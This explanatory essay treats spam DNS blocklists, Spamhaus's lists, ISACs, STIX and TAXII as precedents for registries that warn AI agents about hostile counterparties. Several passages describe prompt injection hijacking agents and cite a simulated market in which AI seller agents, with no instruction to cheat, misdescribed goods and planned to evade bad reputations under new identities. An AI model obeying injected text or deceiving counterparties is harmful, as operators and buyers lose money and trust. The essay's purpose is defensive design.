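# Spam blocklists and cybersecurity threat-intelligence sharing as precedents for AI agent registries

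## What would a registry of hostile counterparties do, and why compare it with spam blocklists?

A registry of hostile counterparties would be a shared record that warns AI agents about parties that cheat or manipulate them. Mail operators have published shared lists of abusive senders since 1997, and companies have exchanged signs of cyberattack for about as long. These precedents provide a good deal of evidence on how well shared warnings work.

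An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions for a person or company, such as buying, browsing or negotiating. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which deal only with their users, because agents also deal with the outside world, such as a flight-booking website. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and bears its losses. A counterparty is any person, site, tool or other agent that the agent deals with, and a hostile counterparty is one that tries to cheat, manipulate or hijack it.

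Consumers can already buy such agents. OpenAI's Dots browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, and they have come with a $20 monthly subscription since 2 December 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a recently bought television on sale for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. According to CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026), scammers use AI to make convincing copies of real online shops, and shopping agents often can't tell the copies from the originals.

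### One seller and 501 buyers

Suppose a small firm's purchasing agent buys a battery from a seller it has never dealt with, and the seller advertises a high-quality battery but ships a poor one. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulate a market with this kind of trade in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*. In their simulation, a seller earns $4 by honestly selling a good product and $1 by honestly selling a poor one. Selling a poor product as a good one earns the seller $6 and leaves the buyer $4 worse off.

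The seller then tries the same trick on 500 other operators, whose agents have no record of the first sale. Chan and colleagues use the term "agent instance" for a model set up for one particular user, with its own tools, memory and history of interactions. What one instance learns stays in that instance unless somebody builds a channel to share it. If all 500 agents buy, the seller makes $3,006 on 501 sales, against $2,004 for selling good batteries, and the operators lose $2,004 in total. If a warning reaches all 500 in time and they heed it, the operators lose $4 and the seller makes $6, far less than honest sales would have earned.

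An experiment by Lei and colleagues is decent evidence that AI sellers will behave like this when they have the opportunity. The buyers and sellers ran on GPT-4o, a model that is old by now, and none were instructed to cheat. When only public ratings restrained the sellers, an average of about 46 in 357 transactions were counterfeit. When sellers could also stake a deposit on a listing, which they forfeited if a buyer proved it false, the figure fell to 14 in about 462. Each market was run only five times, and the payoffs made cheating the most profitable choice wherever nobody enforced honesty. The experiment doesn't show how often real markets give sellers that opportunity.

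Misdescribing goods is also only one kind of trick. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tests three others in a simulated market where restaurants' agents deal with customers' agents: psychological persuasion, fake credentials and prompt injection. Prompt injection is text planted to make an agent that reads it obey someone other than its user. Text that hijacks one agent will probably work on many others that run on the same model, so the second victim is easier to find than the first. The battery seller can stand for all of these cases.

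### Three things that go by the name of registry

An identity registry records who an agent or a seller is. Chan and colleagues compare it to licence plates, which tie a car to a driver. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) surveys five approaches, which mainly establish identity and help agents find one another and learn what each can do. An entry may be only the agent's description of itself. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) makes this objection to Agent Cards, the files in which agents advertise their skills under one common protocol.

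A reputation registry records how others rate a party. *ERC 8004*, a standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, keeps ratings in a separate registry from identities and lets clients score an agent from 0 to 100. Averaging such scores does little to expose fraud. If the battery seller has 99 scores of 90 and the cheated firm adds a zero, the average only drops to about 89.

A blocklist records parties that someone has caught doing harm, preferably with what they did and when. The battery seller would have a single entry, recording that it advertises new batteries but ships worn ones and when it was last seen. Only this kind of registry is fully a warning system. The seller may have a valid identity and a high rating when it cheats its first buyer, and Ethereum's standard includes a caution that registration cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities are "functional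 and non-malicious".

The three rely on each other. A blocklist needs a stable name to list, which identity registries supply, and a run of bad ratings may be the first sign that a seller belongs on the blocklist. An operator can instead keep an allowlist, a list of parties to accept, and refuse or further check all others. That protects the 500 buyers from the seller, but it also shuts out every honest newcomer.

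### From the first victim to the last

Shared warning systems all have roughly the same six steps: observe, report, check, distribute, act and expire. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence*, by Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, describes a very similar lifecycle for cybersecurity.

Someone first has to notice the fraud and extract an indicator from it, which is an observable sign that would let someone else recognise the same threat. For the battery seller, this might be a web domain, a payment account or the wording of the listing. Paine and colleagues point out that an attack that yields no indicator is of little use as a warning. The battery fraud is hard even to notice, because the fault shows up after delivery, perhaps weeks later, and a firm that doesn't test its batteries will never find it.

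The firm then has to report what it saw to whoever maintains the list. Some maintainers rely less on victims' reports and gather their own evidence. *Reading the Tea Leaves*, by Li, Dunn and colleagues, examined 47 feeds of suspicious internet addresses and eight of malicious files. A feed is a regularly updated supply of such indicators from one source. It found that some suppliers run honeypots, which are decoy machines put online to attract attackers, while others pass on what users and organisations submit. The maintainer of an agent registry could likewise send out decoy purchasing agents.

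The next step is to check the report, because it might come from a competitor, or the firm's agent may have misread an honest listing. Context helps with this. Paine and colleagues regard an indicator without context as nearly useless for defence, and want it shared with details such as its role in the attack, when it was last seen in use and how long it is likely to stay valid.

Maintainers distribute their lists as either snapshot feeds, which supply the whole current list at regular intervals, or event feeds, which supply only new discoveries, such as those from the past day.

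The recipient then decides what to do, since the list itself doesn't block anything. Lewis and Sergeant (2012), in *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices*, a guide to the lists that mail servers query through the internet's directory of names, insist that administrators are responsible for their own filtering decisions. An administrator may refuse listed senders outright or count the listing as one of several factors in a score. Similarly, a purchasing agent could refuse the seller, ask its operator, or buy only if a third party holds the payment until someone has tested the battery.

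Finally, the entry should expire. Listings often outlive the conduct that caused them, and a listed address can pass to a new owner, so Lewis and Sergeant recommend treating listings as temporary unless the reasons for them still hold. The maintainer of a snapshot feed removes old entries, but the recipient of an event feed must decide how far back to look. Li and colleagues used 30 days for their own comparison, a period several of the snapshot feeds also used.

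A weak early step, such as noticing or reporting fraud, does less damage when the attacker keeps going. Suppose each victim has a 50% chance of noticing the fraud and a 20% chance of reporting it once noticed. The maintainer then hears from one victim in ten. If victims act independently, the chance that at least one of the first 20 reports the seller is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The chance is 10% if the seller cheats one victim and disappears.

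### What to measure

A list's quality depends on how many hostile parties it includes, how current it is, how often it wrongly includes innocent ones, and who contributes to it.

Coverage is the share of all hostile parties of a given kind that the list contains. If A is the list and T is the true set of hostile parties, coverage is |A∩T|/|T|. For example, if 1,000 of a market's 100,000 sellers are hostile, and 400 of the list's 500 entries are correct, coverage is 400/1,000, or 40%.

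The other 100 entries are false positives. They make up 20% of the list (100/500) but only about 0.1% of all innocent sellers (100/99,000), and people easily confuse the two rates. An agent deciding how seriously to take a warning needs the first, while an honest seller wondering about the risk of being listed needs the second. A maintainer could therefore truthfully advertise an "error rate of 0.1%" even though one in five listed sellers is innocent.

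The term "false positive" also covers a listed party that is partly at fault but that nobody can block without harming innocent users. If the battery seller trades through a large online marketplace and the list includes the marketplace's domain, blocking that domain blocks the seller along with several thousand honest shops. Lewis and Sergeant describe the same problem in email, where some lists include whole ranges of addresses because of evidence against only a few of them.

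In practice nobody knows T, so Li and colleagues assemble smaller sets whose status is certain. Suppose that in the market above investigators can prove that 800 sellers are hostile and that 60 of the 500 entries are innocent. The list then covers at most 500/800 of the hostile sellers, or 62.5%, and at most 440/500 of its entries are correct, or 88%. The true figures were 40% and 80%, so a reader who mistakes these upper bounds for estimates will overrate the list.

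Latency is the time between the start of hostile activity and its appearance on a list. It is also hard to measure, because attackers don't announce when they begin, so Li and colleagues count from when an indicator first appears in any feed they follow. Suppose the battery seller starts on Monday, and one feed lists it on Wednesday and another on Friday. The actual latencies are two and four days, but their method gives zero and two. If the warning arrives after 200 of the seller's 500 further sales, the operators have already lost $804, and the list can save at most the remaining $1,200.

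Freshness is how current a list is. It depends on latency and on how quickly the list drops outdated entries. *Evaluating Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Ali, Hwang and Lin, 2025) instead measures freshness by how recently a source updated its information. That is simpler to check, but a list can add new entries every hour and still be full of outdated ones. The paper also reports that one testing institute registers around 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day, which gives an idea of the volume a maintainer may face.

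Free-riding means using shared information without contributing any. The cheated firm has already lost its $4 and can keep its own note to avoid that seller. Reporting the fraud would take some staff time and might save strangers $2,000. Each of the other 500 operators faces the same choice when it is the first to be cheated by another counterparty. Free-riders harm the list mainly by not reporting the frauds they see, since a warning stays useful however many operators read it.

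### Why mail and cybersecurity

Mail servers and company networks resemble purchasing agents in three ways that make a shared list useful. They must deal with strangers, since a mail server that accepted only known senders would be of little use. The same attackers return repeatedly, so one victim's experience predicts the next one's. The defenders are also many and separate, and each has what Li and colleagues call "a limited footprint", a view too small to spot most attackers alone. The comparison is weakest on identity. Spammers moved when lists caught them, but moving took some work. Lewis and Sergeant recount that after the first public list hit senders at fixed addresses, spammers began relaying their mail through other people's unsecured servers. An agent may be able to take a new name in seconds. In the simulated market of Lei and colleagues, about 63% of probes for this tactic found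 sellers planning to shed a bad reputation by returning under a new identity.

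## How does a DNS blocklist work, and how did mail servers come to rely on it?

A DNS blocklist (DNSBL) is a blocklist that mail servers check through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. While an unfamiliar server is still connecting, the receiving server sends one short query to check whether that server's address is on the list, and usually gets an answer within milliseconds. The first DNSBL grew out of two engineers' list of addresses that had sent them spam.

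### From cutting off networks to refusing mail

Dave Rand and Paul Vixie began that list in 1997, according to *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010), a specification of how such lists work. Levine recalls that they listed addresses for spam and for other behaviour they found objectionable, but the rule Vixie stated at the time was narrower. In July 1997 somebody suggested adding Eugene Kashpureff, whose group had been injecting false data into DNS. Vixie thought this was perhaps a worse offence than spam, but he refused because the list was only for those who persisted in sending or relaying unsolicited mail (*what's up, AlterNIC?*, 1997).

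Rand and Vixie first distributed the list as routing data, through the protocol that networks use to exchange routes for traffic. A network that took this feed discarded everything it would otherwise have sent to a listed address, as if the address were a black hole, and people came to call the list the Realtime Blackhole List.

This method blocked web pages and all other traffic along with mail, but only in one direction. In an exchange with Vixie (1997), *BGP blackholing spam*, one operator described how listed servers' connection requests still arrived but the replies never got back to them. The servers kept retrying, which turned a mild source of spam into a flood of half-open connections. One badly configured server retried every minute for each message in its queue.

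Operators also differed over which networks they could block. Another operator had to exempt a listed internet provider nearby because the two companies' customers probably wrote to each other. Vixie agreed in the same discussion that the list was "not for everybody", but would not email it to operators to review first. Partly for legal reasons, Vixie insisted on a protocol that made it possible to withdraw an entry at once, without anyone else's help. An emailed copy could have kept blocking a network long after Vixie had cleared it.

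The change to DNS came on 3 October 1997. In *History Question*, Vixie (2008) writes that Eric Ziegast, who worked for Vixie's company, was tidying the configuration of its mail server and disliked rejecting all traffic from listed networks "when rejecting only e-mail would do". Ziegast converted the routing file into DNS records and wrote a four-line rule that made the mail server look senders up. Levine credits Rand and Vixie with this step, but Vixie's account is probably more reliable, because he credits Ziegast and admits he never imagined that the software could do such lookups.

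The DNS version quickly became more popular than the routing feed. Levine explains that many network managers wanted to refuse spam but weren't prepared to take a routing feed. Mail servers already used DNS to find out where to deliver mail, so administrators could add the list with a few lines of configuration.

### One lookup

Suppose a server at 192.0.2.99 connects to deliver a message, and the receiving server uses a blocklist at bad.example.com. Under Levine's specification, the receiving server reverses the order of the four numbers in the address, adds the list's domain, and asks DNS for the address of 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com. DNS returns 127.0.0.2 or a similar address if the sender is on the list, and otherwise replies that the name doesn't exist.

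The address must be reversed because internet addresses run from the general to the specific, while domain names run from the specific to the general. Reversing it lets a maintainer list a whole range with one wildcard entry. For example, *.2.0.192.bad.example.com covers all 256 addresses that begin with 192.0.2.

The answer is a code written as an address beginning with 127. Computers use these addresses to reach themselves, so a program that mistakes the code for a real address and tries to connect to it will reach only its own computer. The list can also supply a line of text giving the reason for the listing, which the receiving server often passes on to the sender when it rejects the message.

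The last number in the blocklist's reply can show why an address is listed. Some lists add together the numbers for each reason. If 2 stands for a server that relays strangers' mail and 4 for one infected with malicious software, such a list can return 127.0.0.6 for an address that is both. Other lists return a separate code for each reason. Levine notes that most mail servers treat any code simply as a listing.

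That habit is risky because some codes now mean that the query failed. Spamhaus, a non-profit that maintains the best-known lists today, returns 127.255.255.252 when the list's name is mistyped and 127.255.255.255 when a user sends too many queries. Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions* warn that neither code means the sender is on a list. Yet Levine's specification requires mail servers to treat any returned address as a listing, so a server that follows it may refuse all incoming mail once it exceeds its query quota.

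The receiving server may reuse each answer for a set caching time before asking again. Levine suggests this time might be several days for a list of home connections, which changes slowly, and far shorter for a list of addresses seen sending spam, which might change every few minutes. Spamhaus' *DNSBL Access Comparison Table* gives 60 seconds for its older free service and one second for its newer services. If one address sends a server 600 messages spread evenly over a minute, the server queries the list about once under the first setting and about 60 times under the second. The shorter time allows Vixie's quick withdrawals, but the maintainer has to answer many more queries.

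Two test addresses show whether a list is still working. Every list of IPv4 addresses must include 127.0.0.2 and must never include 127.0.0.1. If 127.0.0.2 is missing, the maintainer may have emptied the list or shut it down. If 127.0.0.1 is present, the list is probably reporting every address as listed, as some retired lists have done. Levine recommends that users check both periodically. A registry for AI agents could easily do the same with one fictitious seller that is always listed and another that never is.

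A maintainer can also learn about mail traffic from the queries. Most users send one for each incoming message, and Levine reports that some maintainers have used their logs to estimate how much mail particular addresses send. If purchasing agents queried a registry before each deal, its maintainer would likewise learn whom they were about to deal with. Heavy users of mail blocklists usually download a copy and query that instead, which reduces traffic and keeps their queries private.

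### How entries get on and off

Much of the evidence comes from spam traps, which are email addresses that no real person uses, so any mail they receive is unsolicited. *DNS Blocklist Basics* (Stith, 2020) explains that Spamhaus runs its own traps and honeypots and also receives data from hosting companies and internet providers. Investigators and automated rules then check the data against the criteria for each list. Stith gives daily volumes of 7.5 billion mail connections and 3 million domains. Traps record spam automatically, so this evidence doesn't depend on a victim noticing the abuse and agreeing to report it, as it does with the cheated firm.

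Some early maintainers also scanned other people's mail servers, often without permission, to see whether they would relay a stranger's message. Many people considered the scanning itself abusive.

Maintainers disagree with their profession's advice on how much to disclose. Lewis and Sergeant want maintainers to make their criteria for listing and removal easy to find. But Spamhaus publishes only general examples of the behaviour that puts a machine on its list of hijacked machines, because spammers could use the details to avoid being listed. This precaution is sensible, but an innocent sender has to guess why it was listed. In August 2025, an automated Spamhaus list included the servers of the network operators' mailing list where Vixie had discussed the original blocklist. Levine (2025), in *FYI*, was surprised because the list's error rate had seemed quite low, and described some of the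 clues it uses as obscure, such as a link to a domain that shares its name servers with a phishing site.

How an address is removed from a blocklist depends on whether it was listed automatically or by hand. Automated lists mostly drop an address when the signs of abuse stop. An administrator can also request early removal from Spamhaus' automated list of spam senders. Spamhaus grants these requests without question, within limits, but relists the address as soon as it detects the problem again. Removal from its hand-kept list is slower. Only the internet provider responsible for the address can request it, and Spamhaus asks how the provider solved the problem.

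### What a listing can mean

Spamhaus has four main lists of addresses. An entry means something different in each, and not every entry is an accusation. The table draws on Spamhaus's page for the Spamhaus Blocklist and on *Combined Spam Sources (CSS)*, *Exploits Blocklist (XBL)* and *Policy Blocklist (PBL)*.

| List | What an entry means | Size | How an entry ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spamhaus Blocklist (SBL) | Researchers believe that spammers or other abusers control or use the address | 30,000 to 40,000 listings, some of them whole ranges | The provider fixes the problem and asks for removal |
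| Combined Spam Sources (CSS) | Automated rules have recently detected suspicious mail from the address | 2 to 4 million listings | It usually expires three days after the last detection |
| Exploits Blocklist (XBL) | A machine at the address shows signs that somebody has hijacked it | About 2 million listings | It expires some time after the signs stop |
| Policy Blocklist (PBL) | The address should never send mail directly to strangers' servers | More than 1.4 billion addresses | The network changes its policy, or a user obtains an exclusion |

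The first two are lists of observed abuse, although the CSS also includes some hijacked machines. An SBL listing can extend beyond the address involved in the abuse. If a network's operator ignores Spamhaus' notices for long enough, Spamhaus may list the network's own infrastructure or even the entire network to put pressure on the operator.

The CSS gains 300,000 to 400,000 listings a day. Dividing its size by that figure gives an average listing time of very roughly 5 to 13 days. Most listings last three days beyond the final detection, so the average address seems to keep sending suspicious mail for about two to ten days.

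The XBL lists hijacked computers, whose owners may have no idea that their machines are sending spam. Mail servers refuse mail from these computers as a precaution, not as a punishment. An AI agent hijacked by prompt injection would be in much the same position.

The PBL lists addresses that should not send mail directly, whether or not they have sent spam. It covers almost 40% of routable IPv4 addresses, and Spamhaus' *The Policy Blocklist* explains that it consists largely of home connections and other addresses whose mail should go through their provider's server. Networks declare many of these ranges themselves in advance, so a receiver can refuse mail from a hijacked home computer on its first attempt, before anyone has detected the hijacking. In 2007, Iverson found in *Spamhaus ZEN* that the XBL and PBL did most of the blocking, while the manually maintained SBL alone caught very little.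 By analogy, an operator might declare that its customer-service agents never sell anything, and a purchasing agent could then refuse an offer from one without knowing its history.

Spamhaus also publishes a list called DROP, for networks so bad that others should refuse all their traffic. The original routing feed also blocked all traffic from the networks it listed. *Spamhaus Lists 150,000 Hijacked IPs From a Fake NTT Network* (Touil, 2026) reports a case from this December. A network posing as the Japanese telecoms company NTT had taken over about 150,000 addresses, and Spamhaus put them on both DROP and the SBL. Most of the listed addresses, 131,072 of them, were in two blocks that belonged to Siemens.

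Spammers spend time and money changing addresses, so other lists target parts of the message itself. A domain blocklist covers domains that appear in links or senders' names. The lookup is the same except that the domain isn't reversed, so a query about invalid.edu might go to invalid.edu.doms.example.net. Spamhaus' *Available Zones* shows separate codes for domains that belong to bad actors and legitimate domains they have abused. It also shows a list of domains that first appeared within the past 24 hours, with a code for each domain's approximate age in hours. Even without evidence of abuse, a receiver may prefer to wait a day before trusting a new domain, because some criminals register domains daily and use them immediately.

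Content-fingerprint lists contain hashes, short codes calculated from a file or piece of text. Identical files have the same hash, so a receiver can recognise a malicious attachment whoever sends it. Spamhaus' hash list also covers email addresses, web links and cryptocurrency wallets found in spam. The battery seller could change its domain in minutes, but a receiver with a list of payment accounts could still recognise it if it kept the same account. Changing a single character completely changes an ordinary hash, so the makers of the spam filter Rspamd supply "fuzzy" hashes, which can match messages that are similar but not identical.

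### Reject, delay or score

The simplest response is for the receiving server to reject a listed sender during the connection. The server then doesn't have to receive the message or run it through a virus scanner and other filters, and the sender gets a failure notice with the reason. A server that instead accepts spam and returns it later often sends it to an innocent third party, because most spam has a forged sender address.

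Checking a blocklist before reading would matter more for an AI agent than for a mail server, because reading a hostile page may be enough to hijack an agent, while reading spam does a mail server little harm.

Alternatively, the receiver can delay the message by reporting a temporary fault. Proper mail servers try again later, but much spam software doesn't. If the sender does try again, the blocklists may have added it by then.

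A listing can also just add to a message's spam score. Suppose a filter marks messages as spam at five points, and the administrator assigns three points to a listed sender and two to a suspicious link. An ordinary message from a listed sender then gets through, but one with a suspicious link is marked as spam. Intra2net's *Results for sbl.spamhaus.org* includes a sample rule for SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter. The rule gives links to SBL-listed sites a score of zero, with a note to adjust it, so the listing has no effect until the administrator changes the score.

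Receivers need this freedom because the same entry can be good evidence in one situation and useless in another. Levine gives the example of a home connection. A receiver has strong grounds to refuse mail that comes directly from one, but mail that comes from one through the provider's mail server looks just like an honest customer's. Spamhaus therefore wants receivers to look up only the connecting address in the PBL. Some online forums use the list to block visitors anyway, which locks out ordinary people at home.

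In practice, many receivers reject all mail from addresses on ZEN, the combined version of Spamhaus' lists, so a listing takes effect at all of them at once. *Scaleway Hosting Email Hit by Spamhaus SBL Listings* (Touil, 2026) describes how the SBL disrupted email for some customers of Scaleway, a hosting company, this month by listing several of the company's IP ranges.

A maintainer with this much influence can also set rules for senders who have never abused anyone. Generator Labs' *Spamhaus Now Requires HELO and rDNS* describes a requirement that Spamhaus began to introduce this autumn. Every sending server must identify itself with a valid name, and the name listed in DNS for its address must point back to that address. Senders that don't comply can end up on the CSS or XBL, so the blocklist, which began as a record of abusers, is becoming partly a way to enforce identity.

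### Who maintains the lists, and who pays

*AbuseBox* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a monitoring tool that checks 60 DNSBLs, but their influence varies greatly. Spamhaus, which Steve Linford founded in London in 1998 and which is now based in Andorra, says its data protects 4.5 billion people. It has over 80 servers around the world and answers billions of free queries a day.

Running a blocklist costs money. When the original list was barely past the prototype stage, Bush (1997) expected that maintaining the list of spammers would take more resources than distributing it, and asked other network operators in the *BGP blackholing spam* discussion to pass on the feed and send donations. By 2004, the routing version of the list was still available, but for a fee (Vixie, *BGP list of phishing sites?*, 2004).

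The usual solution now is to charge heavy users. Under Spamhaus' terms of use, small and medium-sized organisations can query its public servers free for non-commercial purposes, while internet providers, companies that sell spam filters and other commercial users need a subscription. A commercial partner, Spamhaus Technology, sells the subscriptions and also runs a newer free service that is replacing the old one. Spamhaus returns an error to many queries that arrive through public DNS services because it needs to identify the network that is asking to tell whether it qualifies for free use.

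Other maintainers have similar arrangements. SURBL's *Usage Policy* allows free queries for organisations with fewer than 1,000 users or 250,000 messages a day, and a paid data feed funds the project. Rspamd's *usage policy* limits free use of its fingerprints to 5,000 non-commercial queries a day. Institutions can also share access. In Britain, the academic network Janet supplies a maintained copy of Spamhaus' lists to every organisation connected to it, according to Jisc's *The Spamhaus Zen lists in Janet*.

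The people on the list could pay instead, but then the maintainer would earn more by listing more people and making removal difficult. Virus Bulletin's *New RFC describes best practices for running DNS-based lists* (2012) advises against using any list that charges for removal. Spamhaus never charges for removal, and warns that anyone who offers to get an address off its lists for a fee is running a scam.

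## How do ISACs, STIX and TAXII move threat information between organisations?

Anyone can query a mail blocklist for its maintainer's judgement. Companies also warn each other about threats, often explaining what they saw. Many do so through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a membership body that collects reports from companies in one industry, analyses them and sends out the results. STIX is a standard format for writing these warnings so that computers can process them, and TAXII is a protocol for delivering them.

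### What an ISAC does

ISACs go back to a US presidential directive of 22 May 1998 on critical infrastructure, the systems such as power, telecommunications and banking that the economy and government cannot do without. In a white paper on the directive, the Clinton Administration (1998) gave each sector a government department as its contact, with the Treasury responsible for banking and finance. Officials were to encourage the owners of these systems to create a private centre for sharing and analysing information. According to a summary by the Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Justice Department, the centre was meant to gather and analyse companies' information and pass it to industry and to a new FBI warning centre.

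The directive required federal departments to tell the FBI's centre what they knew about threats and attacks, as far as the law allowed. The administration preferred companies to take part voluntarily, and would regulate only if the market clearly failed.

The financial sector's centre, FS-ISAC, opened in 1999, and its members include banks and insurers. Suppose a bank finds emails that lead its customers to a copy of its login page. It sends the page's domain to FS-ISAC, where an analyst can check whether other members have seen it, add what the centre knows about the attackers and remove anything that identifies the bank. The other members then receive a warning about an attack that may not have reached them yet, without learning which competitor was attacked. A public blocklist could distribute the domain just as well, but a bank may be more willing to describe an embarrassing incident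 to a closed group.

An ISAC's warnings often carry a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, which limits how far recipients may pass them on. FIRST (2022), an international association of security response teams, maintains the current version, which has four labels. Only the people in the exchange may see TLP:RED information. Recipients may share TLP:AMBER within their own organisation and with its clients, TLP:GREEN within their wider community, and TLP:CLEAR with anyone. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, this version renamed the WHITE label CLEAR and added AMBER+STRICT, which restricts sharing to the recipient's own organisation.

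These labels work only if recipients respect them, and an AI agent could easily violate one by accident. If a purchasing agent told a seller why it had refused to deal with them, as mail servers often do when they reject a message, it could reveal an AMBER warning to the seller the warning was about. The seller could then change its domain.

### A fraudulent domain in STIX

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, introduced STIX in 2012, and the standards body OASIS later took over its development. According to OASIS (2021), its work started from specifications that the US Department of Homeland Security contributed, and its members approved the current versions of STIX and TAXII in June 2021. The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing service uses both, and a 2015 law gave companies legal protection for sharing threat information. OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1* (2025), a set of minor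 corrections, lists staff from FS-ISAC, the National Council of ISACs, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America as members of the committee that developed the format, so some of its intended users helped design it.

STIX divides a warning into objects, each describing one thing, such as an indicator, a piece of malicious software or an attacker. Suppose the firm that bought the poor battery tests it on 1 December and traces the seller's domain, voltbarn.example, back to 2 November. The firm could publish an indicator object with the fields below. The rules come from the standard, OASIS (2025).

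| Field | Example | Required? | If the firm leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| pattern | `[domain-name:value = 'voltbarn.example']` | Yes | The object breaks the standard |
| valid_from | 2 November 2026 | Yes | The object breaks the standard |
| valid_until | 31 January 2027 | No | The indicator has no end date |
| confidence | 80, on a scale from 0 to 100 | No | The firm's certainty is unspecified |
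| revoked | false | No | The value counts as false |
| created_by_ref | The firm's identity | No | The source is undefined |

The pattern specifies what a computer should look for. It could instead describe a file's hash, or perhaps the text of a hostile prompt. The start date can be earlier than the warning, so other firms can search their records for purchases from the same domain since 2 November.

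The firm can also create a campaign object for the whole battery fraud, and a relationship object recording that the indicator "indicates" the campaign. If the seller opens a second shop under another domain, the firm can link a new indicator to the same campaign, so recipients can see that the two shops are connected. OASIS admits that this link is a shortcut, because an indicator detects something the campaign often uses rather than the campaign itself.

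Suppose that on 3 December another firm's agent receives two offers from voltbarn.example. That firm can publish a sighting, an object that points to the indicator and can also record how many offers there were, when they arrived and who saw them. Only the pointer is required, because a firm may want to report that it encountered the seller without disclosing where or how. A count of zero means that somebody looked for the indicator and didn't find it.

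A sighting is good evidence that the domain is still active, but weak evidence that the seller is dishonest. If the first firm had listed an honest shop by mistake, every purchasing agent that visited the shop could generate another sighting, and the most popular shops would accumulate the most sightings. A registry that raised a seller's risk score with each sighting would therefore make some of its errors worse. It would need to record encounters with a seller separately from new reports of being cheated.

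The second firm also can't correct the original indicator, because only an object's creator may publish a new version or revoke it. Revocation is permanent. Anyone who disagrees has to publish a separate object and leave recipients to choose between the two. Restricting changes to the creator stops strangers from deleting warnings, but if the first firm goes out of business without setting an end date, its mistaken indicator stays valid indefinitely.

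Freshness depends mainly on the validity dates, the revocation field and the dates of sightings. Certainty depends on the confidence score, the creator's identity and any supporting evidence. Of these, the format requires only the start date of the validity period. Making a field compulsory ensures only that it is filled in, so if OASIS required a confidence score, a busy analyst could still enter 50 every time.

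### How TAXII delivers it

OASIS's *TAXII Version 2.1* (2021) sets out how one computer, the client, collects these objects from another, the server. The client might belong to a firm that runs purchasing agents, and the server to an ISAC or a company that sells threat information.

A client that doesn't already have the server's address can look it up through DNS. The server then lists its separate areas, which might each serve a different group of members. All traffic is encrypted, and the client usually has to prove who it is. A username and password is the suggested method, but TAXII allows others, and each community decides who gets access. A server may leave out objects that a client has no permission to see, so two members can send the same request and get different results.

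Next, the client requests a list of collections, which are sets of objects on the server. One collection might hold high-value indicators and another only indicators from the past 24 hours. Each entry shows whether this client may read from the collection, add to it, or both. An ISAC could therefore let every member read its warnings but only its own analysts publish them.

The client then requests every object that the server has added since a given time, normally the time of the client's last check. The server sends the oldest first and may limit how many it sends at once. If the server has added 250 objects and the limit is 100, the client needs three requests. Each response includes the time at which the server added the last object in that response, and the client can start from there at its next check.

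The "added" time is when an object was added to the server, according to the server's clock. An indicator for a fraud that ended in January looks new if somebody uploads it in December, so to find current warnings, a client must also check the dates inside each object.

Removals reach recipients less reliably than additions. A revocation is a new version of the object, so a client that polls for new objects should receive it. If the server's owner deletes the object instead, a client that asks only for additions gets no notice of the deletion and may keep its copy indefinitely. TAXII has no rule on how long a server must store anything, and STIX has none on what recipients should do with revoked objects.

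A client with permission to add objects can upload them and then check whether the server has accepted, rejected or is still processing each one. The current version of TAXII only reserves names for planned channels that would push new warnings to subscribers immediately, so clients have to keep polling for them. Polling every hour delays each warning by up to an hour, or half an hour on average. The battery seller would hardly notice such a delay, but a phishing site that is online for only a few hours might escape many of the intended blocks.

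### What ten public sources contained

*Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes CTI-Lense, a system the researchers built to measure how people use STIX. They started with 84 services connected with the format. Of these, 23 were inaccessible, 19 were closed or charged for access, and 32 used STIX but didn't publish any STIX data. The remaining ten supplied 10.4 million objects dated from October 2014 to April 2023, or about 6.4 million without duplicates. Because the study left out closed communities, its results may not apply to what ISAC members send each other.

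**Volume.** The ten sources published an average of 2,063 different objects a day. Jin and colleagues consider this far too few compared with the roughly 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day. They may be right, but the comparison is rough because the average includes early years when people shared much less, and many of the new programs are presumably slight variants of each other.

Two sources, AlienVault OTX and Hail a TAXII, provided about 79% of all objects, counting duplicates. Hail a TAXII stopped publishing in June 2022. Around 38% of the objects from a typical source repeated something it had already published, rising to 69% at the worst source. Only about 4% of objects duplicated another source's. A recipient therefore has to remove duplicates from each feed and still needs several feeds.

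**Timeliness.** The sources were quickest to publish malicious links, listing 72% of them no later than the day they first appeared on VirusTotal, a service that checks files and links with many antivirus engines. They were much slower to list malicious files. Only two of the ten sources included the first known samples of Mirai, which hijacked internet-connected devices, and WannaCry, which encrypted victims' files for ransom. Those two sources took 43 and 55 days to list Mirai and 96 and 109 days to list WannaCry. Later variants took 10 to 50 days on average to appear. Two famous attacks are a small sample, but these delays are long given an estimate, cited in the study, that 54% of malware samples are active for only a day.

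The researchers also found that the daily number of incidents on Malpedia, a reference site for malware, helped predict the number of STIX objects a few days later. From this, they report that sources share STIX data two to four days after a security incident. That claim is stronger than their test supports, because the test did not check whether the objects were related to the incidents, and the researchers themselves call the evidence of causation weak. They found no such relationship with newly published software vulnerabilities.

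Jin and colleagues use **coverage** to mean how much of the STIX format people use, not the share of hostile parties on a list. Producers used six of the eight object types in STIX 1 and 15 of the 20 in STIX 2, but indicators made up 99% of the STIX 1 dataset and 95% of the STIX 2 dataset. The STIX 2 dataset had 2.3 million indicators but only 151 campaigns and 1,273 sightings, or one sighting for every 1,840 indicators. So although STIX allows the campaign link and the second firm's sighting in the battery example, almost nobody publishes this kind of information.

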